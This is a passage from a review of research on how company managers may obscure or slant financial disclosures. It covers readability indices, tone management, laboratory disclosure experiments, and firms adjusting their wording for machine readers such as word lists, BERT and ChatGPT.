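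The study by Lo and colleagues is the best evidence I know of from filings that some of the complexity is deliberate, but it leaves room for doubt. They had to infer which companies had managed their earnings, and they must have been wrong about some. A company that has changed its assumptions about its machines also has something complicated to explain, so even an honest account of that year would be harder to read than an honest account of ordinary growth.

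*The Primacy of Numbers in Financial and Accounting Disclosures* (Siano and Wysocki, 2019) posed a more damaging challenge to Li's result on current earnings by counting the numbers in the text, which Li and almost everyone else had discarded. Siano and Wysocki started with 1,095 Wall Street Journal articles on the economy, whose writers had no company to defend. Sentences with numbers had about 12 percent fewer long words than sentences without them, and scored almost 4 points lower on the Fog index. A writer who has a figure needs fewer abstractions. For example, only one of the four words in "Operations lost $5 million" is long, but all four words in "operating performance deteriorated considerably" are.

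Profitable companies put more numbers in their MD&As. Siano and Wysocki repeated Li's regression on 63,119 reports from 1994 to 2017 and found the same link between profit and readability. The link weakened sharply when they controlled for the share of numbers in the text, and in some versions of the regression it disappeared. They got similar results with the Bog index and with about 20,000 quarterly reports from 1987 to 1993. *Text analysis in financial disclosures* (2021), a review of the field, concluded that this finding limits the usefulness of readability research and may undermine it.

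Managers may still be obscuring bad news, though. A manager with a bad year might leave numbers out because they are easy to understand. Siano and Wysocki accept that managers may choose both which numbers to include and how to word the text according to what they want readers to see. In that case, controlling for numbers also removes some of the obfuscation. Their work mainly weakens the claim that managers with bad results use long words. It does not test Li's finding about profits that fade.

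### Analysts as a benchmark

*Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures* (Bushee, Gow and Taylor, 2018) studies earnings calls, where analysts' questions provide a benchmark that filings lack. Suppose the questions on Aldine's call have a Fog score of 13, and managers elsewhere typically score 15 when their analysts score 13. If Aldine's managers score 18, the paper's method attributes 15 points to information and 3 to obfuscation.

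The obfuscation part was associated with a decline in liquidity of up to 12 percent at median values, according to *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures*, Arnold's (2018) digest of the paper for the CFA Institute. Liquidity is how easily investors can trade a share without moving its price, and it falls when they suspect that the person on the other side of the trade knows more than they do.

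Conference calls also suit the question better than filings do. *Financial statement comparability and managers linguistic choices in conference calls* (2023) notes that much of a filing is standard language that barely changes from year to year, while managers' language varies from call to call and is subject to fewer rules. A change in how managers speak is therefore more likely to be a choice.

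Barth, Mansouri and Woebbeking (2025) also found evidence that difficult language can be informative. On US earnings calls from 2005 to 2019, more financial jargon went with narrower bid-ask spreads. The spread is the gap between the prices at which investors can buy and sell a share, and dealers widen it when they fear they are trading with someone better informed. Managers and analysts both know finance well, so technical terms may be the quickest way for them to be precise. A reader who treated every difficult word as suspicious would flag some of the most informative managers.

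### Tone that the results don't justify

A company can also write plainly and mislead its readers by sounding too cheerful. In one respect tone is easier to study than complexity, because a company's results give a rough idea of how cheerful it ought to sound. Huang, Teoh and Zhang (2014), in *Tone Management*, estimated this for earnings press releases. In simplified form, their regression is

tone = a + b₁ × performance + b₂ × risk + b₃ × complexity + residual

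The coefficients come from the whole sample, so the first four terms give the tone that a company in a given position would normally use. The residual, or abnormal tone, is the part of the tone that the company's position does not explain, and Huang and colleagues treat it as the managers' choice.

Suppose that in a typical press release from a company with Aldine's loss and risks, negative words outnumber positive ones by 0.2 percent of all words. In Aldine's release, positive words outnumber negative ones by 0.9 percent. Its abnormal tone is the difference, 1.1 percentage points. A very profitable company could publish the same words and have an abnormal tone of zero.

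Companies with abnormally upbeat releases tended to have lower earnings afterwards. Their share prices rose when the release came out and fell later, which suggests that investors believed the tone until the results contradicted it.

The residual contains everything the regression leaves out, and some of that is innocent. Managers might sound upbeat because they know of a large order that is not in the figures yet, but then earnings should rise, and they fell. Sincere optimism is harder to rule out. A chief executive who believed that Aldine would soon replace its lost customer would publish the same upbeat release as one who was feigning confidence, and the same disappointing results would follow.

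*Mixed Messages by Firms' Managers* (Tabatabaei, 2025) compared the tone of press releases and conference calls about the same quarter. Managers presumably believe much the same things about the business on both occasions, so sincere optimism is a less plausible explanation for a difference in tone. Inconsistent tone predicted poor share returns later, after adjusting for the market. However, some of the inconsistency may come from the analysts, whose questions on the calls determine which subjects managers have to discuss.

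### Crashes and missing figures

Li found no link between hard-to-read reports and later share returns, which left it unclear what managers gain from writing them. Kim, Wang and Zhang (2019), in *Readability of 10-K Reports and Stock Price Crash Risk*, argued for looking at sudden price falls instead of average returns. If managers hide bad news, it accumulates until they can no longer contain it, and then it comes out all at once. A share that loses 30 percent in a single week has the same annual return as one that drifts down by 30 percent over the year, but only the sudden fall looks like hidden news coming out.

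The study covered 52,879 firm-years from 1994 to 2014 and used the version of the Fog index that does not count familiar business words as complex. A crash meant a week in which a share's return, adjusted for the market and the industry, was at least 3.09 standard deviations below its average for the year. If returns followed a bell curve, about 5 percent of companies would have such a week in a given year, but 22.5 percent did in the sample. An increase of one standard deviation in the Fog score raised the estimated probability of a crash in the following year by 0.52 percentage points, from 22.5 to about 23 percent. In an earlier study, the equivalent figure for accounting manipulation was 1.73 points.

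The link between hard-to-read reports and crash risk is also small, and it depends on the control variables. In a simple comparison, companies with hard-to-read reports scored higher than companies with easy-to-read ones on two of the three measures of crash risk and lower on the third.

The more detailed results are more persuasive. Kim and colleagues found a stronger link between hard-to-read reports and share price crashes at companies whose good news was temporary or whose bad news was lasting, where managers held more stock options, and where lawsuits were less likely. Hard-to-read reports did not predict sudden jumps in the share price, as they might have if complicated companies simply had more volatile shares. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened accounting rules, earnings manipulation no longer predicted crashes in the sample as a whole, but it still did among companies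 with hard-to-read reports. Kim and colleagues infer that managers use obscure text to keep readers from questioning manipulated figures.

A business can also become riskier and harder to describe at the same time. Kim and colleagues still found the same result after controlling for many measures of risk and for changes in them, but no set of controls can cover everything managers know about their business.

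Other companies may obscure poor prospects by giving less detail. In *Strategic Use of Volume of Financial Items in 10-K Reports*, Cheng, Fu and colleagues (2023) counted how many of up to 440 accounting items a commercial database could record for each company, using 106,831 firm-years from 1976 to 2011. Industry and year explained 72.6 percent of the variation in these counts, and company characteristics added only 1.1 percentage points. They therefore defined the abnormal part of a company's count as its difference from the industry norm that year.

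Companies that reported abnormally few items had lower earnings, cash flows and share returns the following year. The pattern was stronger where few analysts or institutional investors were watching. Counts were also abnormally low at companies that had just matched or beaten the previous year's earnings, a group similar to the one in which Lo and colleagues found complex prose. Part of this is probably withholding, since a company can leave an item out. Merging two items into one total is closer to obfuscation, but the count doesn't distinguish between the two.

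Investors seem to have been slower to notice missing figures than foggy prose, since Li found that foggy prose had no effect on later returns. This is plausible because readers can see jargon on the page, but they notice a missing line in a table only if they know what the table normally contains.

These studies also expose a weakness in the theory of obfuscation. Li treats long reports as a possible sign of hiding, while Cheng and colleagues treat sparse ones that way. They acknowledge that managers might instead bury bad news under extra items, which would have produced the opposite result. If saying too much and saying too little both count as obfuscation, almost any pattern will confirm the theory. The findings can be reconciled, since companies with poor results or prospects seem to write more words and give fewer figures, which also agrees with what Siano and Wysocki found. But this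 explanation would be more convincing if someone predicted that combination before finding it in new filings.

### What the Fog index picks up

Much of this evidence relies on the Fog index, although Loughran and McDonald object that it counts familiar business words as complex. They proposed defining readability as the effective communication of information relevant to a company's value. They thought that style hardly varied between 10-Ks and that the size of the filings was the greater obstacle, so they advised the SEC to worry less about style and encourage managers to write concisely.

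Kim and colleagues note that file size, which Loughran and McDonald recommended instead, can increase when a filing becomes easier to use, because graphics and machine-readable tags enlarge the file. By this measure, Aldine would look more obscure if it added a chart of its falling revenue. Loughran and McDonald addressed a related worry in their original paper, reporting that the link between file size and later volatility did not seem to be a simple by-product of complex companies. Even so, they later proposed measuring complexity instead.

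Kim and colleagues compared the ordinary Fog index with their modified version. Once they controlled for file size, the ordinary index no longer predicted how volatile a share would be after the filing, but the modified version still did. This suggests that the index can be repaired to some extent. It is also a little worrying that the result depended on which version they used, because the two have a correlation of 0.90.

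Researchers have not agreed on a replacement. Loughran and McDonald's newer measure counts words that describe complicated business and financial arrangements. *Huge If True* (2026), a study of how share prices react to earnings surprises, found a correlation of −0.05 between this count and a measure of how hard companies are to value, based on accounting and price data. The paper presents this as a sign that the two provide independent checks on its results, but if both measured difficulty for investors, they would probably agree at least a little. *Embracing Large Language Models* (Ke, Hu and Peng, 2026) proposes an AI-based measure of readability. *Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets* (2025) raises the question of whether a score designed for human readers still reflects how accessible a report is when software reads it.

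*Lost in the fog* (2025) compared MD&As with almost 10 million other financial documents and found that MD&As have become harder to read over the past few decades, while most other financial texts have become easier. Companies with good and bad news alike file MD&As, so the trend probably owes more to regulation, legal caution and more complicated businesses than to managers hiding particular losses. Li compared filings from the same year, which removes the trend from his results. A researcher who scored a single company over twenty years could easily mistake the trend for growing evasiveness.

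### From wording to intent

A correlation between bad news and difficult text cannot show that managers meant to hide anything. The evidence is better when managers' reasons for hiding vary more than the difficulty of what they have to explain. Stock options and executive pay provide some of this variation. One study that Efretuei and Hussainey review found that companies with highly paid chief executives wrote less readable explanations of pay, and that these explanations improved under oversight. Large pay packages may have more parts to describe, but that would not explain the improvement under oversight.

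Kim and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Li and Zhang, which found that managers under greater pressure from short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, made their reports of bad news more complex. There is also evidence against deliberate obscuring. Efretuei and Hussainey describe one study in which managers adjusted what they wrote about research and development to inform readers, and another that found no sign of opportunism in the readability of tax notes.

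It is also unclear whose intent a 10-K would reveal, because several managers and lawyers usually write it together. Much of its style is habit. Of the companies in the least readable fifth of Li's sample, 45 percent were still there a year later, compared with the 20 percent expected by chance. A company that writes badly every year may have nothing particular to hide in any given year. But more than half had left that fifth within a year, so habit still leaves companies considerable room to choose how they write.

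Researchers who study filings cannot give two managers the same news and give only one of them a reason to hide it. They have had to run that comparison with people in a laboratory.

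## Laboratory experiments on complex and slanted reports

In a laboratory, the experimenter knows the truth, decides what each person gains by hiding it, and sees what both the writer and the reader do. Researchers who study company filings can't do all three. Participants obscured bad news when they stood to gain from doing so, and they did gain, because readers made mistakes. Many of those readers said afterwards that they had expected the bad news.

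### A secret number in up to twenty pieces

*Complex Disclosure* comes closest to the position of a company that must report. Jin, Luca and Martin recruited 294 people aged 25 or under, mostly undergraduates, to play 30 rounds of a game at Harvard Business School. In each round a computer paired them at random and made one the sender and the other the receiver. A round went as follows:

1. The computer drew a secret number from 1 to 10, each equally likely, and showed it to the sender.
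2. The sender chose the length of the report, from 1 to 20 numbers. Lying and staying silent were impossible, because the computer wrote the report, using random whole numbers between −10 and 10 that added up to the secret number. If the secret number was 2, a report of length one said "2", and a report of length five might say 7, −4, 9, −8, −2.
3. The receiver had 60 seconds to guess the secret number, without paper or a calculator.
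4. Both players learned the secret number, the length of the report, the guess and their own payoff.

Receivers earned 110 points for a correct guess, 102 if they were off by one and 57 if they were off by four. The sender's payoff depended only on the receiver's guess. A guess of 10 earned the sender 110 points, a guess of 5 earned 38, and a guess of 1 lost 54. The experimenters paid a dollar for every 150 points.

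Senders chose reports of six or more numbers 57 percent of the time, and reports of 15 or more numbers 38 percent of the time. If receivers had been suspicious enough of long reports, the choice of length would have unraveled, as silence does in theory, and every sender with a 2 or more would have reported simply.

| Secret number | Senders who chose 15 to 20 numbers | Senders who chose 1 to 5 numbers | Receivers' average guess |
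|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.8% | 14.5% | 2.18 |
| 2 | 72.1% | 11.5% | 2.92 |
| 3 | 61.6% | 19.0% | 3.40 |
| 5 | 39.0% | 34.4% | 5.17 |
| 7 | 19.8% | 58.3% | 6.89 |
| 10 | 9.4% | 79.6% | 9.60 |

A low number is no harder to report than a high one, so the difficulty of explaining bad news cannot account for this pattern. Researchers who study filings have never been able to rule out that explanation as clearly. The result also goes beyond Bertomeu's model, in which obfuscators gain by hiding among good companies whose news is complicated. In the experiment, senders gained from obfuscation even though none of them had complicated news.

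Complex reports benefited senders even though the median guess was right for every secret number. When the secret number was 1, receivers who made a mistake could only guess too high. For reports of 20 numbers, the secret number averaged 3.5 and receivers' guesses averaged 4.1. Part of that gap arose because one in ten receivers of these reports ran out of time, and the computer then guessed at random for them. Without those cases, the average overestimate falls from 0.66 to 0.48.

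Measured from the lowest possible payoff, senders with a 2 earned 71 percent more than they would have if everyone had reported simply. Senders with a 3 earned 16 percent more, and senders with a 10 earned 4 percent less. Some people with low numbers reported simply anyway. As receivers, the same people tended to guess one too high when a sender was candid, perhaps to reward the candour.

### Suspicious readers who trusted their arithmetic

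Receivers could have guessed too high because they were naive and didn't realise that a long report suggests a low number. Or they could have realised this, but ignored the report's length because they were overconfident in their own addition.

The hidden number was 1, 2 or 3 in 56 percent of the reports with 15 or more numbers, and 7 in only 5 percent. Suppose a receiver adds up such a report and gets 7, and that she gets half of these sums right, with errors equally likely to be of any size up to nine in either direction. There is only about an even chance that her total is correct, because 7s are rare in long reports. If she believes she gets nine sums in ten right, she will put the chance at about 90 percent.

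After the last round, the experimenters asked participants to estimate the average secret number behind reports of 16 to 20 numbers. They answered 2.5 on average, when the true average was 3.6. These answers were lower than suspicion of the reports justified, yet as receivers the participants had guessed 4.2 on average. Judged by their answers after the last round, only 12.6 percent were naive. The experimenters also gave 160 participants a test of four sums with 20 numbers each. About a third got all four right, and about a third thought they had done better than they had.

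To compare the two explanations, the experimenters simulated receivers' guesses. When the secret number was between 4 and 7, real receivers guessed 0.10 too high on average. Simulated receivers who made realistic errors but knew their own limits guessed 0.18 too low. When 12.6 percent of them were made naive, the average guess was still 0.15 too low, but making them overconfident instead produced guesses 0.02 too high. Adding naivety to overconfidence did not improve the overall fit.

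In an early draft, Jin, Luca and Martin wrote that receivers correctly inferred what complexity meant but were overconfident about their ability to assess complex reports. Another draft by Jin and colleagues also attributed the success of obfuscation to overconfidence. The published version of *Complex Disclosure* says only that the mistakes could come from naivety or overconfidence. This caution seems right, because the experimenters asked about beliefs only once, at the end, and did not pay for accurate answers, so people may have played the game with less suspicious beliefs than they later reported. Participants overestimated by more if they were more naive or more overconfident.

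Still, both the simulations and a small follow-up favour overconfidence. The experimenters told 70 participants exactly how often each answer would occur and then gave them more sums. The participants still overestimated the 1s by an average of 0.95 and the 2s by 0.82. They had overestimated them by 1.33 and 1.27 in the game, but with so few people the improvement could be chance. An investor who has heard that companies hide bad news in difficult text may therefore be little better protected than one who hasn't, if he is sure that he understood the text.

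### What readers learn from feedback

In a companion experiment, *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015), 324 participants played 45 rounds in which the sender could either report the exact value of a secret number from 1 to 5 or send nothing. In theory, only senders with a 1 should ever stay silent.

In sessions without feedback, senders reported 4s and 5s more than 90 percent of the time, 3s about 80 percent of the time, and 2s only about 42 percent of the time. When senders left the message blank, the number averaged about 1.8, but receivers guessed about 2.3 on average. Senders who kept the same role throughout estimated afterwards that receivers' average guess for a blank message had been 2.27, close to the actual 2.24.

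Other participants learned the secret number after every round. In their last 15 rounds, receivers who saw a blank message guessed 1.50 when the secret number averaged 1.46, so their overestimate had almost disappeared. Over the same rounds, receivers who got no feedback and always played that role guessed 2.18 when the average was 1.59. Statistics about senders' behaviour helped much less. After round 45, the experimenters showed some participants how often senders in their session had reported each number, but these participants' guesses did not change significantly over five further rounds.

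In *Complex Disclosure*, by contrast, senders kept obfuscating even though players got feedback after every round. In the last ten rounds, senders with a 1 or a 2 still chose reports of 16 numbers on average. Receivers' average error on long reports fell from 1.27 in the first ten rounds to 1.00 in the last ten. The experimenters conclude that senders stop staying silent when players get feedback, but keep making their reports complex.

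The two experiments are less comparable than this suggests. In the silence game, receivers with feedback overestimated by about 0.29 in the first 15 rounds and by nearly as much in the next 15. They improved only after round 30, and the complexity game lasted only 30 rounds. The average participant also received 7.5 silent messages in the silence game but fewer than six long reports in the complexity game. Receivers might have improved in a longer complexity game, though we might expect slower learning there, because a receiver who trusts silence too much can lower her next guess, while one who adds badly can't fix that by the next round.

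Investors get much worse feedback than either group. A shareholder who misreads Aldine's report may see the share price fall eight months later, but he can't learn from the fall which sentence he misunderstood.

### True statements that cover too much

Aldine could also write that it had lost "a customer accounting for more than 10 percent of revenue", which is easy to read and true of a customer that accounted for 38 percent. Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021), in *Spin Doctors*, tested this kind of vagueness on 158 people in Munich, who played 15 rounds with secret numbers from 0 to 5.

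Half of the senders could report any range that contained their number, so a sender with a 2 could say "2 to 5". A naive receiver would guess the middle of that range, 3.5. A sophisticated one would guess 2, like the buyers of Grossman's apples. Senders with a 2, 3 or 4 most often chose the range from their number up to 5, which misleads a naive receiver most. Receivers' guesses clustered at the bottom and in the middle of the range. On average they guessed a quarter of the way up, while the true number was 13 percent of the way up.

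Deversi and colleagues classed 57 percent of receivers as sophisticated, meaning that they guessed the midpoint in fewer than 15 percent of the rounds in which they did not learn the exact number. Feedback helped here too. Receivers of silent or vague messages guessed 32 percent of the way up the range in the first five rounds and 19 percent in the last five, which was still too high.

The other half of the senders had to give their exact number or say nothing. They disclosed 52 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for senders who could be vague. Banning vague statements mainly helped naive receivers, who took such statements at face value. Their errors were smaller by about a quarter of a point. The effect on receivers as a whole was too small to distinguish from chance, except when Deversi and colleagues looked only at rounds in which senders had played as the theory predicts.

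The numbers that receivers guessed in these experiments had no personal significance for them. In Hagenbach and Saucet's *Motivated Skepticism*, some senders' messages concerned something that affected the receiver's self-image, and receivers were less sceptical when scepticism would have led them to an unwelcome conclusion. Investors who already own a company's shares may likewise be less sceptical when scepticism would lead them to bad news.

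### Managers writing and investors reading

In *Firm performance, reporting goals, and language choices in narrative disclosures*, Asay, Libby and Rennekamp (2018) asked experienced managers to write about a company's performance, and varied the performance and the managers' goals. Reports of bad news were harder to read than reports of good news, but only among managers with a stronger motive to make themselves look good. The gap arose mainly because these managers wrote more clearly about good news, and less because they deliberately obscured bad news.

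This suggests another explanation for what Li found in 10-Ks. If profitable companies work harder to write clearly, loss-making companies' reports will be harder to read by comparison, even if none of them tries to hide anything. Readers may still come away with too favorable a view if companies report good news in plain text and bad news in ordinary corporate prose, but a regulator looking for deliberately muddled paragraphs would not find many.

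The managers did slant the bad news in other ways. They wrote more about the future, gave reasons for the poor performance, and used more passive verbs and fewer personal pronouns. "We wrote down the plant" might become "the plant was written down". Li's filings differ on this last point, perhaps because no single manager writes an MD&A.

Asay, Libby and Rennekamp (2018) ran another set of experiments in *Do features that associate managers with a message magnify investors' reactions*. They found that personal pronouns affected how investors responded to a disclosure, because the pronouns made it seem more credible. A manager might therefore weaken the response to bad news by leaving out "we", without hiding any of the news.

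Similarly, Rennekamp found in a 2012 experiment that small investors reacted more strongly to both good and bad news when the press release was easier to read. Text that is easy to read feels more reliable, so people act on it. A manager can therefore weaken the reaction to bad news by writing awkward prose, even if every reader finds the news.

In a 2014 experiment by Tan, Wang and Zhou, positive wording changed investors' judgements of future earnings only when the text was hard to read. It then made less sophisticated investors more optimistic and more sophisticated ones less optimistic, apparently because the latter took cheerful, difficult prose as a warning. Whether a company gains by writing this way would depend on how sophisticated its shareholders are, as in Aghamolla and Smith's model.

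Unclear writing also has a drawback for managers. The University of Iowa's *Study finds clearly written financial statements are good for both investors* describes an experiment in which 203 stock traders read a real company's press release, with the company renamed "Jackson's Sports Stores". One group got a version in clear language, with bullet points and tables. Scott Asay, who ran the study, explains that investors who read an unclear release are more likely to rely on analysts and the business press, so managers lose the chance to make their own case.

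### Small stakes and no lawyers

The sums at stake in the secret-number games were tiny. In the complexity game, a receiver who missed by one lost about 5 cents, and senders with a 2 gained 71 percent, or about 12 cents, by obfuscating. People might read more carefully for more money, so Jin and colleagues gave 57 receivers in the silence experiment one more guess at ten times the usual rate. These receivers missed out on about 9 percent of what they could have expected to earn, compared with about 10 percent before, and the difference was not significant. But a perfect guess still earned only $4.40, so the test is weak evidence of how a fund manager with millions invested would read.

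Senders in these games also faced no legal risk, and they had no reputation to protect because the computer kept matching them with strangers who did not know their identity. Aldine will face many of the same shareholders next year, and some of them may sue. Real managers may therefore obfuscate less readily than students. But they may be better at it, since they have weeks to draft, lawyers to advise them, and control over where in the report the bad news appears.

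Each receiver worked alone, whereas thousands of people can read a 10-K, and a few experts who understand it can move the share price. Individual errors in the laboratory therefore do not produce an error of the same size in the market. Bloomfield argues that prices only partly reflect hard-to-find facts, which is a reason to think some of the error survives, but these experiments did not test his argument.

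The complexity in the experiment also differed from that of a company report. Adding up 20 numbers is tedious, but it has one right answer, and people know roughly what it involves. *Complex Disclosure* cites a 2020 experiment by de Clippel and Rozen in which senders could make receivers count red and blue balls. Most senders obfuscated there too, so their behaviour does not depend on arithmetic. Jin, Luca and Martin leave some questions to later experiments, including whether readers overrate their understanding of difficult prose as they overrate their addition.

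## How companies changed their wording once machines were reading

The readers in those experiments were people, but by 2016 software was making more than three-quarters of all downloads of company reports from the SEC's website. The list of negative words that Loughran and McDonald published in 2011 had also become a standard way for software to score a report's tone. If managers write for whoever is reading, companies with many machine readers should have started avoiding those words after the list came out.

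Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?*, using annual and quarterly reports that US companies filed from 2004 to 2016. They found the change they expected, but it was modest, and the list is less certain to have caused it than they suggest.

### Who was downloading the reports

From 2003 to mid-2017, the SEC kept a public log of requests for filings on its website. Cao and colleagues counted an internet address as a machine on any day when it downloaded filings from more than 50 companies, and they also counted web crawlers identified in the log. In the first seven days after filing, machines downloaded annual and quarterly reports 360,861 times in 2003 and 165 million times in 2016.

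Managers can't know how many machines will download a report they are still writing, so the measure is the logarithm of the average number of machine downloads for the company's filings over the previous four quarters. One standard deviation on this scale is nearly a sixfold difference, from about 90 expected downloads for the median filing to more than 500.

A download does not prove that anyone analysed the text. Cao and colleagues traced the busiest addresses to large investors where they could. Half of the top ten investors were hedge funds that trade by algorithm, led by Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma. But the top 20 investors made only about 2.5 million downloads over the whole period, a tiny fraction of the total for 2016 alone. Most of the machines belonged to others, perhaps data vendors or academics.

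Trading data give better evidence that at least some of the machines were reading in order to trade. When machine downloads were one standard deviation higher, the first profitable trade after a filing came 13 to 22 seconds sooner. The bid-ask spread also widened more after the filing, which is consistent with some traders having read the report faster than others.

Companies whose filings were downloaded more by software also made those filings easier for software to process, for instance by formatting tables so that a program could separate them from the text. A one standard deviation increase in machine downloads was associated with an increase of about 0.2 standard deviations in machine readability. Downloads by people had no such association, which suggests that companies were responding to software rather than to general popularity.

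Clean tables help everyone who uses software, but in Cao and colleagues' model of the market they also make it more worthwhile to slant the text. The model has a trader whose software scores a report, and managers who can make the score more cheerful at a cost that rises with the square of the slant. It follows from their equations that the best slant for the managers is

slant = (k / 4c) × S / (S + N)

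where k is how much the managers care about the share price, c is the cost of slanting, S is the variance of the company's value and N is the variance of the noise that enters when software reads the report. If S and N are equal, the fraction is one half. If the company removes all the noise, it is 1, and the managers slant twice as much, because the trader now acts more boldly on the score. The result depends on an assumption that the trader never corrects for the slant.

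### The word list as a natural experiment

Companies with many machine readers differ from those with few in size, trading volume and much else, so simply comparing the two groups would prove little. The publication of the word list in 2011 provided something closer to an experiment, because managers writing for software had previously had no standard list of finance words to avoid. The older Harvard list served as the control. If managers had merely become more upbeat, the words on each list should have become rarer, but if they were reacting to the new list, only the words on that list should have.

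In simplified form, Cao and colleagues estimated

share of negative words = b₁ × (machine downloads × after 2011) + b₂ × machine downloads + controls

b₂ is the association between machine downloads and negative words before the list came out, and b₁ is the change in that association afterwards. The controls include downloads by people, size, profitability, sales growth, share returns and volatility. The stricter version also compares each company with itself. Cao and colleagues left out filings from 2011.

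After 2011, a one standard deviation increase in machine downloads was associated with a further fall of 0.09 to 0.11 percentage points in the share of words on the new list. The average share was 1.63 percent, so a 30,000-word report would lose about 30 of its 490 negative words. The share of Harvard words rose by 0.02 to 0.05 percentage points, but only the larger figure is statistically distinguishable from zero.

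This pattern suggests that managers replaced some of the newly listed words with words that only the Harvard list counts as negative. The June 2022 draft of the paper describes the opposite substitution, with managers using words from the new list in place of Harvard synonyms, but that would have raised the new list's count and lowered the Harvard count. The two lists share many words, and dropping those would have lowered both counts, so other Harvard words must have become more common to make up the difference. Those words were not necessarily synonyms of the dropped ones, because the Harvard list also counts words like *tax* and *cost* as negative.

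Aldine could make such a change in a minute. "Our largest customer terminated its contract and sales declined" contains two listed words, "terminated" and "declined." "Our largest customer brought its contract to an end and sales were lower" gives a human reader the same facts without either word, so a program that counts words will rate the report as less negative.

"Declined" was among the words whose use fell most between 2004–2010 and 2012–2016, along with "restatement", "misstatement", "omitted" and "alleged". The ten words with the largest percentage falls became 10 to 35 percent less frequent. For each word, that is a drop of less than one use per filing, so the overall change must have come from small drops in many words.

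Companies with many machine readers also cut back on words from Loughran and McDonald's other lists. The figures below come from the stricter regression, which compares each company with itself.

| Word list | Average share of all words | Further change after 2011 per standard deviation of machine downloads | Change relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative (Loughran-McDonald) | 1.63% | −0.09 points | −5% |
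| Negative (Harvard) | 4.04% | +0.05 points | +1% |
| Litigation ("claimant", "tort") | 0.97% | −0.10 points | −10% |
| Uncertainty ("approximate", "contingency") | 1.43% | −0.04 points | −3% |
| Weak modal ("could", "possibly") | 0.52% | −0.06 points | −12% |
| Strong modal ("always", "must") | 0.30% | −0.01 points | −4% |

The change in the last row is small, but a manager trying to sound confident would have no obvious reason to avoid "always" and "must". Loughran and McDonald had found that share prices responded less well to reports with many such words, which a manager would be unlikely to learn except from research like theirs.

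### Whether the list caused the change

Cao and colleagues argue that the 2011 paper's publication date was close to random, because finance papers take an unpredictable number of years to get into print. That makes it unlikely that companies changed their habits in the same year for some other reason. But the paper had been freely available online since 2009, so managers and investors could have read it before it was published. If some of them reacted early, the comparison before and after 2011 understates the effect, and the argument loses the sharp date it depends on.

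The change may have started before 2011. In the stricter regression, companies with more machine readers already used slightly fewer of the listed negative words before then. For weak and strong modal words, the earlier association was more than half as large as the later change. Companies of all kinds were also using fewer negative words over time. Cao and colleagues respond with a chart of the difference between the two negative word counts. The third of filings most read by machines and the third least read move together until 2011 and then separate. The chart is good evidence that something changed at about that time, but not necessarily because of the list. Between 2009 and 2011, the SEC also phased in a requirement to file financial statements in a format that software could read.

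A more serious problem is that the Harvard list is a poor control for real news, because most of the words it counts are not bad news in finance. If the companies with the most machine readers had simply recovered better from the financial crisis, they would have had fewer restatements and terminated contracts to report. Words on the finance list would then have become rarer while the Harvard count hardly changed, which is the pattern Cao and colleagues found.

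They partly guarded against this explanation by controlling for profit, growth and share returns, which should absorb much of any recovery. The result also held when they added forced departures of chief executives, restatements and restructurings to the regression. These are among the most serious kinds of bad news, but a company can have a bad year without any of them.

The differences between companies are some evidence that managers were choosing their words. Managers who are about to raise money have more to gain from a good score. Among the quarter of companies whose borrowing and share issues were growing fastest, the shift away from the new list's words, relative to Harvard words, was about a third larger than among the rest. This evidence is weak because a gap of that size would arise by chance about 7 times in 100, even on a one-sided test.

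The difference by legal risk is more reliable. In the quarter of industries where lawsuits were most likely, the shift was 40 percent smaller than elsewhere, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 3 times in 100. Cao and colleagues infer that fear of lawsuits discourages managers from softening their language. Another possible explanation is that companies in those industries have more allegations and terminations to report and cannot describe them in other words.

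I think machine readers probably influenced how companies wrote, and that the list helped direct the change towards particular words. It is much less clear how much of the 5 percent is due to the list.

The evidence also doesn't show that the machines, or the people who used them, were fooled. The main tests measure wording, not whether the companies that dropped the most negative words later had worse results, which is how Huang, Teoh and Zhang tested for misleading tone in press releases. Negative words were a weak predictor of share returns from the start, and Cao and colleagues mention in a footnote that the words became less useful for this after 2011. Goodhart's law would predict that decline if companies had started to manage the score. But trading signals often weaken once researchers publish them, because other investors trade on them until the profit is gone.

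### Software that reads sentences and listens to voices

Companies can easily evade a word list by avoiding the words on it, but investors had better tools by the end of the 2010s. In 2018, researchers at Google released BERT, a language model that uses the order and context of words. It can distinguish a sentence about a felony conviction from one about its reversal, and replacing "declined" with "were lower" should have little effect on its output.

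Cao and colleagues used a version of BERT trained on financial text to classify every sentence in companies' MD&As. The SEC's download log had ended by then, so they measured machine readership by the share of a company's stock held by investment firms that had advertised AI jobs. They also used a measure based on how many people had information technology degrees in the states where the company's shareholders had their headquarters. This second measure is cruder, but investors didn't choose their headquarters because of how a particular company wrote, and most chose them long before AI mattered. By both measures, companies with more AI-equipped shareholders cut their share of negative sentences more after BERT's release.

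If managers were responding to BERT, this finding would matter more than the one about the word list. To lower a score based on whole sentences, a manager has to recast the statement or leave it out, and leaving it out withholds information rather than just changing the vocabulary. But this test is weaker than the first. The data end in 2019, so they cover only one year after BERT's release, and there is no older measure to serve as a comparison, as the Harvard list did. The finance version of BERT used for the scoring dates from 2020, so managers could not have tested their 2019 drafts on it. They would have had to guess what this general kind of software would rate as negative.

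Some managers have changed how they speak. Luke Ellis, who ran the hedge fund group Man Group, took coaching to avoid words and phrases that algorithms might pick up, and described the contest as a "game of cat and mouse". His own firm uses such algorithms, so he knew better than most executives which words they were designed to detect.

To see whether this was common, Cao and colleagues ran 43,462 recordings of earnings calls from 2010 to 2016 through software that rates emotion in a voice. Managers sounded more positive at companies with more machine downloads, by 0.28 standard deviations for each standard deviation of downloads. This difference hardly changed after controlling for how far earnings had beaten forecasts. Managers also sounded slightly more excited. This evidence is only a correlation, because no event like the publication of the word list splits the period into before and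 after. Machine downloads of written reports are also only an indirect measure of who is analysing the sound of a call. A company that attracts more investors of every kind might train its executives to speak better for its human investors.

### Saying less after ChatGPT

The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave ordinary analysts and investors a tool that could summarise a filing and answer questions about it. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, in *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing*, studied its effect on managers' forecasts of future earnings and sales, which companies are free to leave out. They found that companies whose analysts were more likely to use AI issued fewer forecasts.

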